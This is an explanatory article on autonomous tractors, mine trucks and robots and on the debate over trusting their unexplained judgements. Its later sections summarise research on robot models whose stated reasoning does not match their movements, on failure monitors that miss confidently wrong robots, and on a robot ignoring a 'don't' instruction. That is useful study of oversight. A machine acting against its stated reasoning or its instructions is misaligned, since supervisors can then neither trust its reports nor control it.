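# Autonomous machines in physical work: the case for and against letting them act without human review

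## What does it mean for a machine to do physical work without human review?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements during a task, with no person driving it. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy equipment, began selling such trucks for mines in 2008, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Similar machines now till fields, spray orchards, drill blast holes and carry goods through warehouses. Some weigh less than a small car, while Komatsu's most common driverless truck can carry 290 tonnes of rock. Most of their decisions, such as whether to slow down, stop or carry on past something by the track, take effect before any person reviews them. People who build, buy, regulate and work beside these machines disagree about when that is acceptable.

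### A working day in the cane fields

Herman Avalos used to drive tractors for U.S. Sugar, a large cane grower in southern Florida, for eight to ten hours a day. He now sits in a trailer with a laptop and watches the tractors drive themselves, according to Florida Trend's *Future Farming* (2026). They pull heavy discs through the soil to break up roots and weeds before planting. When weeds or rocks clog the discs, Avalos signals the tractor to stop, then goes out to the field and clears the blockage by hand. The tractors follow a map that software assembles from drone photographs, with roads, ditches and other hazards marked on it. They use cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to detect people, animals and obstacles.

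U.S. Sugar tested four tractors on about 16,000 acres in autumn 2025. In May 2026 it launched a commercial fleet of five John Deere tractors with automation kits from the Utah firm Autonomous Solutions, Inc. (ASI), according to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). The tractors work up to 24 hours a day, seven days a week, according to the company's own *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar*, and a single operator at a central command station oversees several at once.

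Five is a small share of U.S. Sugar's tractors, which number about 200 according to DTN's *US Sugar Announces Tech Partnership* (2025), and the company expects to need a decade to extend the system to all its land. It started with discing, which is done before planting, so a mistake ruins no crop. Ditches and canals surround the fields, and an assistant farm manager told Florida Trend that a stray tractor would travel no more than about 100 yards before a physical barrier stopped it. But the managers deliberately chose a farm with difficult ground, including rocks, dust and wet patches. Engineers use the term "operating conditions" for the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which a machine is approved, and much of the safety at U.S. Sugar comes from the choice of those conditions.

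### What counts as review

Human review means that a person checks a machine's decision before the machine acts (approval), while it acts (watching, with the power to stop it) or afterwards (audit).

People chose the boundaries and hazards on the map of a cane field, but the machine makes its own decisions when a sensor picks up something that nobody marked. The map does not amount to approval of those decisions, and no one approves them in advance. Avalos does watch the tractors, but he has four of them, so each would get fifteen minutes of his attention an hour if he divided it evenly, and all of them get less while he is out in the field dealing with a clogged disc.

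Audit is easier to arrange because the machines record so much, and it can catch things that everyone missed at the time. At an open-pit mine in Western Australia, replays showed that a light vehicle had driven through a junction less than ten metres from a driverless haul truck, which had braked to a stop. The vehicle's driver had not stopped, called a mayday or told a supervisor. The case is one of 53 incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) examined in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* for an Australian coal research programme. The replay was useful, but it could not have stopped the truck. A machine therefore counts as working without human review when nobody approves its decisions and nobody watches it act, even if someone checks the records the next morning.

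### From the cab to the empty field

How much a person can check depends largely on where that person is. John Deere's newest combine harvesters keep an operator in the cab while software adjusts the machine's speed. The software slows the combine if it predicts damper crop ahead, and it works towards a throughput target that the operator has set, according to DTN's *New Deere Tractors, Plus Combine, Planter Tech* (2026). Nobody approves each change of speed, but the operator feels it happen. With a driver aboard, the combine is not fully autonomous.

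A person can also ride along without driving. At the Heidaigou coal mine in northern China, safety officers rode in the cabs of the driverless trucks until they left permanently in May 2023, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025).

In on-site supervision, a person is in the same field, pit or building as the machine and can stop it from outside. GUSS, a Californian firm that John Deere bought in 2025, makes orchard sprayers that work this way. According to its brochure (GUSS, 2026), one employee in a pickup truck can monitor up to eight sprayers on a laptop, which shows each one's position, speed and spray rate and gives a visible and audible alert when something goes wrong. The supervisor can also be some distance away and doing other work. For a farm with a single sprayer, the brochure describes the operator driving to the pump and mixing the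 next load while keeping an eye on the screen.

Governments have sometimes required a person to supervise or operate the machine. European governments required on-site supervision for crop robots on trial there in 2020, according to *The impact of regulation on autonomous crop equipment in Europe*, and California's workplace code had for decades required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm machinery.

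Remote supervision removes the person from the site. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a Deere manager explains that a farmer using the large 9RX tractor pulls into a field he has already mapped, adjusts the cultivator and leaves. Sixteen cameras cover the surroundings. AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* reports that when the system detects an obstacle, it checks whether the tractor can proceed, then either continues or sends an alert to the operator's phone. The farmer can open live video at any time, but in practice the software selects most of what he sees. An obstacle that the cameras never register produces no alert, so a farmer who waits for alerts reviews only the cases the system has flagged as doubtful.

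U.S. Sugar's arrangement falls between on-site and remote. The company refers to a central command station, but Avalos's trailer is evidently close enough for him to go and unclog a disc.

The FarmDroid FD20, a Danish solar-powered robot that sows and weeds vegetables and sugar beet, is probably the closest thing to a machine that works with no one watching. It has no cameras, radar or lidar. A trip wire runs just outside its frame, and because the robot moves at a little over half a mile an hour, it stops within an inch or two of anything touching the wire. It also stops at the edge of its permitted area, or when its work drifts outside preset tolerances. Farm Show's *Solar-Powered Robot Seeds & Weeds* reports that the farmer then gets a message, and after a trip-wire stop has to walk out and restart the robot. Nobody needs to watch it because it is slow and weighs under 1,800 pounds, whereas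 the same trip wire would be useless on a loaded mine truck.

### No driver, no supervisor, no explanation

A machine may have nobody in the cab, nobody in charge of it, or nobody who knows why it does what it does. Any one of these can be true without the others, so an empty cab does not show that the other two are true.

A machine with an empty cab may still have a driver. At Heidaigou, Fu Qiang drives a 700-tonne hydraulic shovel with a joystick from a control room. The truck he loads has no driver, either on board or remote. Mining statistics often count both kinds of machine in one total, under headings such as "autonomous and tele-remote".

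The FarmDroid works without a driver or constant supervision, but anyone can check why it does what it does. It records where it sows each seed and later hoes the ground where it sowed nothing. This method does not need image recognition, according to *FarmDroid FD20*, an entry in the technology catalogue of the FAO, the UN's food agency. If the robot cuts down a beet plant, the farmer can compare the seed map with the row and find out what went wrong.

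A machine can make judgements that nobody can explain even with a driver on board. SharpShooter, a sprayer from the American firm Verdant Robotics, identifies individual plants and weeds as it passes over them and treats only the ones it should. Growers already owned these sprayers when Sabanto (2026), a company that converts tractors to run without a driver, announced that SharpShooter now works behind its machines. Removing the driver did not change how the sprayer tells a weed from a crop plant. Machines usually do this through learned perception, in which a neural network is trained on example pictures and has no written rules for what a weed looks like. This produces an unexplained judgement, meaning that nobody can give reasons for it that another person could check. Deere's tillage tractors, which have a supervisor but no driver, also rely on an unexplained judgement, and for a more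 serious decision. A neural network classifies what the cameras see and determines whether the ground ahead is safe to drive over, according to *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar article by a manager at Deere.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A supervisor can stop a machine without understanding it, if there is time. A good explanation of what the machine did helps an investigator, or an engineer trying to prevent the next error, but it can't protect someone who is already in the machine's path.

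### Where the machines are

Open-pit mines have the largest autonomous machines and the best counts of them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues gave a world total of 1,070 autonomous haul trucks for 2022 and cited a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Mining Technology, which published counts by the research firm GlobalData for 2024 and 2025, reported that the number had already passed 1,800 by mid-2024. The newest count is in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

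| Date | Trucks worldwide | In China | In Australia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | not given | 706 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | Mining Technology |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | not given | GlobalData |

China accounts for about 95% of the increase in the last of those years. The growth has been faster than some industry specialists expected. An industry overview dated 2 December 2026, Singh (2026) in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, still forecasts close to 5,000 trucks by 2030, although the July count had already passed that number.

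GlobalData's latest total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, a report by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, cites an official of the China National Coal Association who put the number of autonomous vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines at more than 4,000 in 2025, up from 88 in 2020. That is nearly double GlobalData's Chinese count for July 2025, so the two evidently count different things and at different dates.

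Driverless machines remain a minority even in mining. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports an estimate that autonomous and remotely steered machines make up 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders combined. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks are autonomous or ready to be. Some manufacturers now build machines with no room for a driver. EACON (2026), a Chinese supplier of driving systems, announced in August that its software was driving a cabless truck with a 136-tonne payload. At U.S. Sugar, by contrast, a red toggle switch returns control of the tractor to a person at the wheel.

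Farm numbers are smaller and come mostly from manufacturers. GUSS had more than 250 sprayers working in orchards and vineyards by September 2025 (Tidwell, 2025, *John Deere Expands with GUSS Orchard & Vineyard Sprayers*), and FarmDroid claimed over 500 robots in at least 23 countries. Machinery experts expect tractors to go through a hybrid stage first, in which the farmer drives to the field and then switches to autonomous operation. One contributor to an industry study reported in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* thinks mostly autonomous machinery could start to reach dealers within five to ten years, while another thinks fully autonomous farms are several decades away.

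Warehouses have far more machines than mines and farms combined. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, though many are low carriers that move shelves across floors closed to people. Humanoid robots are newer, and their early jobs have mostly been simple ones, such as moving boxes and parts.

### The case for and the case against

In January 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck as it climbed a ramp in a Western Australian pit. A tyre exploded and damaged the deck, the engine and the empty cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that the regulator's label, "potentially serious occurrence", understates what happened, since automation may well have prevented a serious injury. The main argument for autonomy is that it takes people out of dangerous places and exhausting jobs. Supporters add that more gets done. In U.S. Sugar's trial one operator with four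 tractors covered 238 acres a day, against about 45 for a driver, mainly because the machines ran for longer. The company says it struggles to find people who want seasonal work driving a tractor. If every machine needed its own full-time watcher, most of that advantage would disappear.

Opponents object that heavy machines still move among people, acting on judgements that nobody can inspect or that nobody can correct in time. In August 2014 a driverless haul truck at another Western Australian pit turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not avoid the collision. A vehicle at that speed covers 11 metres every second, so if a supervisor had needed two seconds to notice the danger and press a stop button, the truck would have travelled 22 metres before the brakes came on.

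That collision supports only part of the objection. The truck was too late to avoid it, but the regulator easily explained why. Planners had released a new turning loop in the control system without marking the junction on the ground or telling people what the loop was for. The objection that nobody can inspect a machine's judgements applies more strongly to learned perception, as in Deere's tractors.

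Supporters can fairly point out that a human reviewer would also have been too slow, and that the better remedy is to keep people out of the truck's way. Opponents can conclude from the same 22 metres that, if nobody can step in once the machine has misjudged, someone has to be able to show before it sets off that its judgement is good enough.

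## How does the machine decide, and why can it not say why?

Most of what an autonomous tractor does in a field follows instructions that people wrote and anyone can check. The exception is how it recognizes what lies ahead, which nobody can explain. John Deere's first driverless tractor, a version of its 8R launched in 2022, is a useful example because the company's engineers described the steps to the trade press. Deere has since changed the cameras and processors, but the order of the steps is much the same.

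### One decision, from the camera to the phone

Once the farmer has left the tractor in the field, satellite positioning keeps it on a planned path. The tractor also continuously checks its position against a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, according to SiliconANGLE's *John Deere debuts fully autonomous tractor at CES* (2022). A separate system interprets the camera images and sends its results to the path-planning software, as Power & Motion's *Perception Systems Guide the Path to a Fully Autonomous Tractor* explains.

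Six pairs of cameras on John Deere's autonomous tractor cover every direction. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), the system processes three frames a second. A neural network receives the colours in each frame and the depth, which the system works out from the two views in each pair. The network then assigns every pixel to one of five categories: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the implement the tractor is pulling. Large objects include vehicles, animals, rocks and, evidently, people. BigDATAwire (2022) reported that classifying the pixels takes about a tenth of a second.

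This is learned perception, meaning the machine learned to recognise a rock from labelled images instead of following a written description. Deere's staff collected more than 200 million pairs of images in nearly 20 states. A Deere manager says in DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) that people labelled pixels as ground, sky, tree and so on. Training then adjusted the network's ten million internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels.

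A network of this kind normally gives each category a score, and other software turns the scores into a decision. In a hypothetical example, the part of the image showing a spot eight metres ahead scores 0.70 for ground and 0.25 for large object. Engineers choose the threshold, which is the large-object score at which the tractor must stop. The tractor stops if the threshold is 0.20, but if it is 0.30 the tractor keeps driving and will run over any object that is there.

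The computer on the tractor sends the stop request itself, without waiting for an answer from the cloud. In 2022, an object within about ten metres of the vehicle triggered a stop. A tractor doing 9 km/h would cover that distance in four seconds, during which the cameras would deliver about twelve frames. Twelve frames are better than one, but they are not independent, because whatever makes the network misread a crouching person in one frame is probably still present in the next.

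After the tractor stops, it sends its images to the cloud, where several people review them independently. If they all agree that nothing is there, they restart the tractor. Deere said the whole process takes about 23 seconds. If there is a real object, the farmer gets a notification and either routes the tractor around it, leaving a patch unworked, or drives out to move the object. A person therefore approves each restart but not the tractor's decisions to keep going.

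This account of Deere's own system does not necessarily apply to the tractors at U.S. Sugar, which run on ASI's kit.

### What people wrote and what the network learned

People wrote the tractor's route, boundary and speed limit, and the rule that it must stop when an object is inside the zone. If the tractor leaves its field, an engineer can compare the position log with the boundary and look for the fault. The system learned how to sort pixels, and the rules depend on that sorting.

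Deere uses machine learning here because software cannot be programmed in advance for every condition in the world, according to Julian Sanchez, a Deere director. He says in TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* that AI is very good at interpolating between the examples it has seen. But some objects resemble none of those examples. Willy Pell of Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that built the network, gave BigDATAwire the case of a giant billboard that has fallen into a field. There are too few pictures of fallen billboards to train the network on, so Deere designed the tractor to stop for anything it does not recognise.

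This rule is sensible, but it can't make up for every mistake the network makes. The tractor stops for a billboard that the network fails to match with ground. But if the network confidently scores a flat, brown billboard as soil, the software detects nothing unfamiliar and doesn't stop the tractor.

### A mapped road, a field and a single network

A driverless mine truck, at least in its classic form, needs less learned judgement than the tractor. People map the haul roads, a control system assigns each truck its route and lane, and the truck follows them by satellite positioning. Radar and laser sensors can stop the truck when something solid is in the lane, without having to identify it. The regulator could therefore trace the 2014 collision with the water cart to human planning.

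Deere's autonomous quarry truck combines the two approaches. The operator marks the loading zone, dumping zone and haul route in an app, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*, and the truck has twelve cameras and uses the same learned perception as Deere's tractors.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how two of them work. π0.5 has an image network with 400 million learned numbers, a language model with 2.6 billion and an "action expert" with 300 million. Guided by the images and the instruction, the action expert refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 connects its parts differently but also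 refines random numbers into movements. Neither model has a separate module for matching the words of the instruction to objects in the scene.

Engineers use this kind of design when even the movement is too complicated for written rules. Michael Schwall, a research engineer at Volvo's construction equipment business, told a panel held by iVT International, a trade magazine, that rule-based algorithms cannot mimic the behaviour of an excavator. The machine has no information about what material it is digging or how that material will behave.

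| Part of the decision | Mine truck on a mapped road | Tractor with learned perception | Robot run by a VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | written | written | learned |
| Limits on place and speed | written | written | written, if the builder adds them |
| What is in the way | mostly written | learned | learned |
| What to do about it | written | written | learned |
| How to carry out the movement | written | written | learned |

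The unexplained part of the decision is thus small for the truck, one crucial step for the tractor, and nearly all of it for the robot. A builder can still put written limits around the robot, such as a speed cap or a separately tested emergency stop. Most published research on VLAs uses simulators or small robot arms on tabletops, so it is evidence about the design but not about machines as heavy as a tractor.

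### Why the network gives no reasons

An engineer could print every number in Deere's network and every multiplication it performed on one frame, but nobody could read a reason in the printout. The score for a patch of pixels depends on a very large number of small contributions, and no line corresponds to "this is a leg". Training corrected the network's answers but did not require the steps in between to resemble reasons a person would give.

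*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) points out that a model's decisions become harder to explain as the model gets larger. Little work had been done on this problem in robots at that time. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compare vision-language-action models (VLAs) with conventional robots, whose models of movement and control an engineer can inspect directly. When a VLA fails, they write, there is no principled way to find out why other than watching what it does.

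They tried to improve on that by splitting the internal activity of five VLAs into simpler components, called features, and linking these to 79 concepts about motion, objects and space. When they switched features off one at a time, the robot's performance didn't change in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because the networks hold the same concept in several features. In other cases, especially in π0.5 and an earlier version of GR00T, removing one feature often ruined the task. An engineer who found a feature for "bowl" would still have to test whether it affected the robot's movement.

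### Robots that write down their reasoning

Unlike the tractor's network, some VLAs produce a few sentences of reasoning before each set of movements. A supervisor could read them, but they may not reliably explain what the machine does, because the plan in the text may not match the physical result of the actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

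In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between text and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm. About 81% of the model's texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In 9.0% of those cases the gripper then moved as stated, in 14.9% it moved the opposite way, and in 76.1% it moved no more than two millimetres. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of a mismatch than the cases with little or no movement, because the model may state that it will grasp an object while the arm is still on its way there.

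The researchers then corrected the text as the model produced it. This raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, yet the robot still completed about 78% of its 1,509 attempts. In a smaller test of 100 attempts, it succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 90 times when the researchers substituted gibberish and 91 times with no reasoning at all. These differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the robot needed its reasoning to do the work.

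Another experiment on the same model suggests the opposite. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, then inserted the reasoning it would have written for the right instructions. This raised the robot's success rate by 47.8 percentage points, though it remained 38 points below normal. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the robot could not tell from the picture which task was wanted, and only the inserted text named the right goal. In Karnik's experiments, the instruction itself was correct.

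The two results are compatible if the text is one of several influences on the machine's movements. Its influence would be strong when nothing else supplies the goal and weak when the images or the instruction already do. The text may therefore offer a way to control the machine, but it is not a reliable account of what caused a movement.

A model's written reasoning can agree with the scene and the action and still be a rationalisation, because the model may have computed the action without using that reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. The paper examines 200 driving scenes from Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after further training. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning had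 not changed or had become worse.

Karnik and colleagues had more success with Alpamayo 1.5, a newer model in that family. When they corrected its reasoning, the car braked more, and the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated scenes. Whether a machine's stated reasoning affects its movement evidently varies from model to model, so a buyer would need test results for the particular machine.

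### What researchers can recover

Altering a network's internal activity can reveal causes of its behaviour that its verbal output does not. Grant and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the network π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the robot was attempting another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the object's original position.

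The inserted activity therefore encoded a position in the workspace rather than a general idea such as "pick up the block". This may be why a robot that has learned to put soup in a basket can miss when somebody moves the basket five centimetres. Without the inserted activity, the real arm did find the moved object, so it could detect the change. Other models were harder to override, and one followed the inserted task only 52.1% of the time.

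Grant and colleagues told the robot model π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Telling such a robot "don't" is therefore not a reliable way to keep it away from something. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and another model, GR00T, reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", and to a blank instruction, but much less to abstract rewording or to the name of an object that was not in the scene. Their study measured whether the words changed the movement, not whether the models interpreted them correctly.

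These methods need a laboratory and many repeated runs. Failure detectors attempt the easier job of recognising that a task is going wrong while it is under way, without establishing why. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network on the internal activity of VLAs during successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks not used in its training, the better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork.

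*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when the network's internal activity looks unlike its training data, or when successive plans for the arm repeatedly conflict. The researchers tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each, and scored it on how well it caught failures without raising false alarms. Out of a maximum of 1, it scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with a model called X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. The checks added at most three thousandths of a second to each decision.

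The detector can miss a robot that is wrong but consistent, such as one that confidently ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone where people are nearby.

### Where to set the threshold

Like the tractor, these detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it can go before the machine stops. *SAFE* sets its threshold from successful runs, so that no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%, should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, and it does not limit the number of failures the detector misses.

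Both errors matter, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose a tractor works for 1,000 hours, five people enter its path during that time, and its perception system misses 1% of people. It also makes a false stop every two hours on average, or 500 in total. The five people trigger an average of 4.95 correct stops, so about 99% of all stops are false. If each false stop takes six minutes of somebody's time, the total is 50 hours, equal to 5% of the tractor's working time.

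The detector catches 99% of the people who appear, but they appear so rarely that nearly all its alarms are false. Halving the number of false alarms would only reduce their share of all alarms to 98%. A supervisor who has found nothing after the last fifty alarms may not look very hard after the next one.

Engineers can make the tractor stop more readily or less readily by moving the threshold:

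| Threshold (illustrative) | People missed | Expected misses in 1,000 hours | False stops in 1,000 hours | Share of alarms that are false | Time spent on false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: stops readily | 0.2% | 0.01 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 200 hours |
| Middle | 1% | 0.05 | 500 | 99.0% | 50 hours |
| High: stops reluctantly | 5% | 0.25 | 100 | 95.5% | 10 hours |

At the middle setting, the tractor would fail to detect one person in every 20,000 hours of work. A fleet of 100 tractors working 1,000 hours each would therefore miss five people. Some of them would step aside in time and avoid injury.

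Preventing each additional miss also takes more hours as the threshold falls. In this example, moving from the high setting to the middle one loses 40 hours and prevents 0.2 misses, or 200 hours for each person the tractor would otherwise have missed. Moving from the middle to the low setting loses another 150 hours and prevents only 0.04 misses, or 3,750 hours for each person. Many people would still think that worthwhile, but an owner will notice the lost time every day and may never see the benefit.

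Moving the threshold always reduces one error by increasing the other. Better perception can reduce both, as can quicker handling of the stops. Pell has described how a moth in the lights at night could stop a 40,000-pound Deere machine, because nobody had thought to train the network on insects. Training it to recognise moths removes those stops without making the machine less likely to stop for people. Deere's newer cameras also see 24 metres instead of 16, although the company has used some of that gain to let the machines drive 40% faster. If reviewers cleared each of the 500 false stops in the 23 seconds that Deere quoted in 2022, the tractor would stand still for a little over three hours instead of 50.

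Agni Biswas, a control engineer at Danfoss, told the iVT panel that autonomy is "a probability-based game", in which the hard part is finding the conditions that make a system fail. False stops are easier to find than misses, because every false stop leaves a halted machine and a log entry, while a miss may leave no trace if the person gets out of the way. A farm that counts only its alarms will therefore know exactly how many false stops it had but have very little idea how often its machines failed to detect someone.

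## Is a good record enough, or must the machine's judgement be explained?

Suppose a farm knew that its tractors very rarely failed to detect a person. The owner could rely on that record and let the tractors work unwatched, or could first require an explanation of how the network tells a person from a patch of soil. Philosophers have debated this choice for years, mostly in the context of medicine, bail and loans. Some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to a machine that moves.

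### Trust without understanding

A record of good results leads people to trust many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have long used lithium to steady patients' moods although its mechanism is uncertain. A shepherd can't say how the dog knows which ewe is about to bolt. An experienced excavator driver may sense that a bank is about to collapse without being able to say how.

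Convincing explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, because in theory removing more tissue made recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Requiring an explanation can also lead to deaths. Imagine one tractor that recognises people by written rules and misses 3% of them, and another that uses learned perception and misses 1%. Anybody walking across the field is safer with the second tractor, but a law that required explanations would ban it.

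Those who demand explanations may also be asking more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges and loan officers can give reasons without having to account for what happened in their brains, but those reasons need not describe the mental process that led to the decision, and people are often wrong about their own motives.

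Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks this reasoning into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. For tractors, the second premise looks weaker. An examiner can pass a human driver after a short test because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, such as that someone who can recognise a standing man can also recognise a crouching one. No one has such background knowledge about a network, so the same number of incident-free hours is weaker evidence about the network than about the driver. A network's blind spot also affects every tractor that runs the same software, rather than one tractor at a time as a driver's does.

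These differences are good reasons to ask for more evidence about the machine, but they leave open whether that evidence has to be an explanation.

### What reliability requires

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend trusting computer simulations without understanding them, but they do not defend trusting them on their record alone. Simulations carry out far too many steps for a person to follow and check. Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

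For a tractor, this would mean that a farmer may believe the way ahead is clear if the tractor's perception is usually right about that. But "usually right" is a poor standard when the thing that matters is rare. At three frames a second, a tractor's cameras take 10.8 million frames in 1,000 hours. If five people each come into view for ten seconds in that time, they appear in about 150 of those frames. A system that always reported "clear", even with its lenses covered, would be right in more than 99.99% of frames, so the farmer needs to know how often the system is right when a person is there.

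Goldman's principle also applies only to situations similar to those where the process has already worked. A field looks different at dusk, in dust or when people are kneeling to repair a pipe, and a list of past successes does not show which of those differences affect the network's output.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is the history of successes and failures. The second is verification and validation, in which engineers check that the software does what its design requires and compare its results with measurements of the real world. The third is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives when the model changes. The fourth is expert knowledge, although they consider it rather weak on its own. Unlike Goldman, they require researchers to justify their methods for establishing reliability.

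For a tractor, validation could mean placing dummies in a field and counting how many the tractor detects. A robustness test could repeat the count with different cameras and in low sun. Verification is harder. Engineers can confirm that a high score for "large object" stops the tractor, but they have no written definition of a person to check the network against. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) extends the same theory to medical AI and concludes that reliability can justify trust without transparency. Neither work supports deploying a tractor only because it has not hit anyone so far.

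### What reasons can add

An explanation of a machine's judgement is most useful in conditions that its record doesn't cover. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a system will work elsewhere, or from making good decisions with it. Both concerns also apply to machines on farms and in mines. If engineers knew that a network recognised people mainly by their upright shape, they could predict that it would miss a kneeling worker, even if it had never encountered one.

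The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 shows why it helps to understand how a machine makes decisions and not rely only on its record. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had software that pushed the nose down when readings from a single sensor showed a dangerously steep angle. The sensor failed, and 189 people died. Earlier flights with a working sensor gave no evidence of what would happen when it failed, but anyone who had examined the design could have asked. People had designed that software, so its weakness could be found in the design, whereas an engineer who examines a trained network finds only numbers.

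Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that builders should avoid this problem by using models that people can understand from the start. Rudin also criticises the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, the builder could use the explanation instead. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which those are.

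Rudin's example from image recognition is the saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. A similar map from a tractor might show that the network had used the pixels of a crouching person, but not whether it had classified them as a person or as soil.

Rudin and the defenders of reliability both put little faith in explanations added afterwards, but they disagree about whether a readable model could do the job instead. COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age, sex and past offences predict equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and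 interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data.

Those successes involved tables of facts such as ages and cable records. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. The argument is therefore weakest for the one step in a tractor's decision that nobody can explain. It is much stronger for the surrounding steps, such as setting a speed limit, where a builder has little excuse for using an opaque model.

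Physical work changes the balance between records and explanations in two further ways. First, a defendant who is refused bail can use the court's reasons to appeal, but an excavator's arm moves before anyone can challenge the decision. Second, the results of physical work are usually visible quickly. A farmer can count the beet plants that a weeding robot cut down this morning, whereas a court that keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have offended. Good records of ordinary mistakes therefore build up fast, but records of failures to detect people do not. Knowing the machine's reasons would help most with those failures.

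### Who needs an explanation, and of what

People who ask for an explanation want different things from it:

| Person | What they need to know | Where the answer usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which conditions cause the error, and whether a repair has worked | Saved images, logs and repeated tests |
| Supervisor | Whether to step in now | A live view of the machine's path and of what it has detected |
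| Bystander | Where the machine will go next, and whether it will stop | Steady, familiar behaviour and a marked boundary |
| Injured worker | What happened, and whether someone could have prevented it | Logs, threshold settings, maintenance and training records |
| Court | Whether the maker or owner failed in a duty | The same records, with test results and design decisions |

The engineer would gain most from an explanation of the network itself, but can often manage without one. Training the network on insects fixed Deere's moth problem, and nobody had to work out which of the network's ten million numbers had caused it.

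Predicting what a machine will do helps a bystander more than knowing how it works. FarmDroid's slow robot is easy to be near because it always does the same thing. For robots whose behaviour is harder to guess, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes showing people a robot's poor movements as well as its good ones and asking them to describe what they think it is doing, so that they can predict its path in a new place.

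A network's scores, such as "the pixels scored 0.71 for ground", would explain very little to the injured worker. It would mean more to learn that the maker had set the stopping threshold at 0.30 instead of 0.20 because it wanted fewer false stops, and that it knew roughly how many people the tractor would miss as a result. People made those decisions and can give reasons for them. The regulator could explain the 2014 water-cart collision in the same way.

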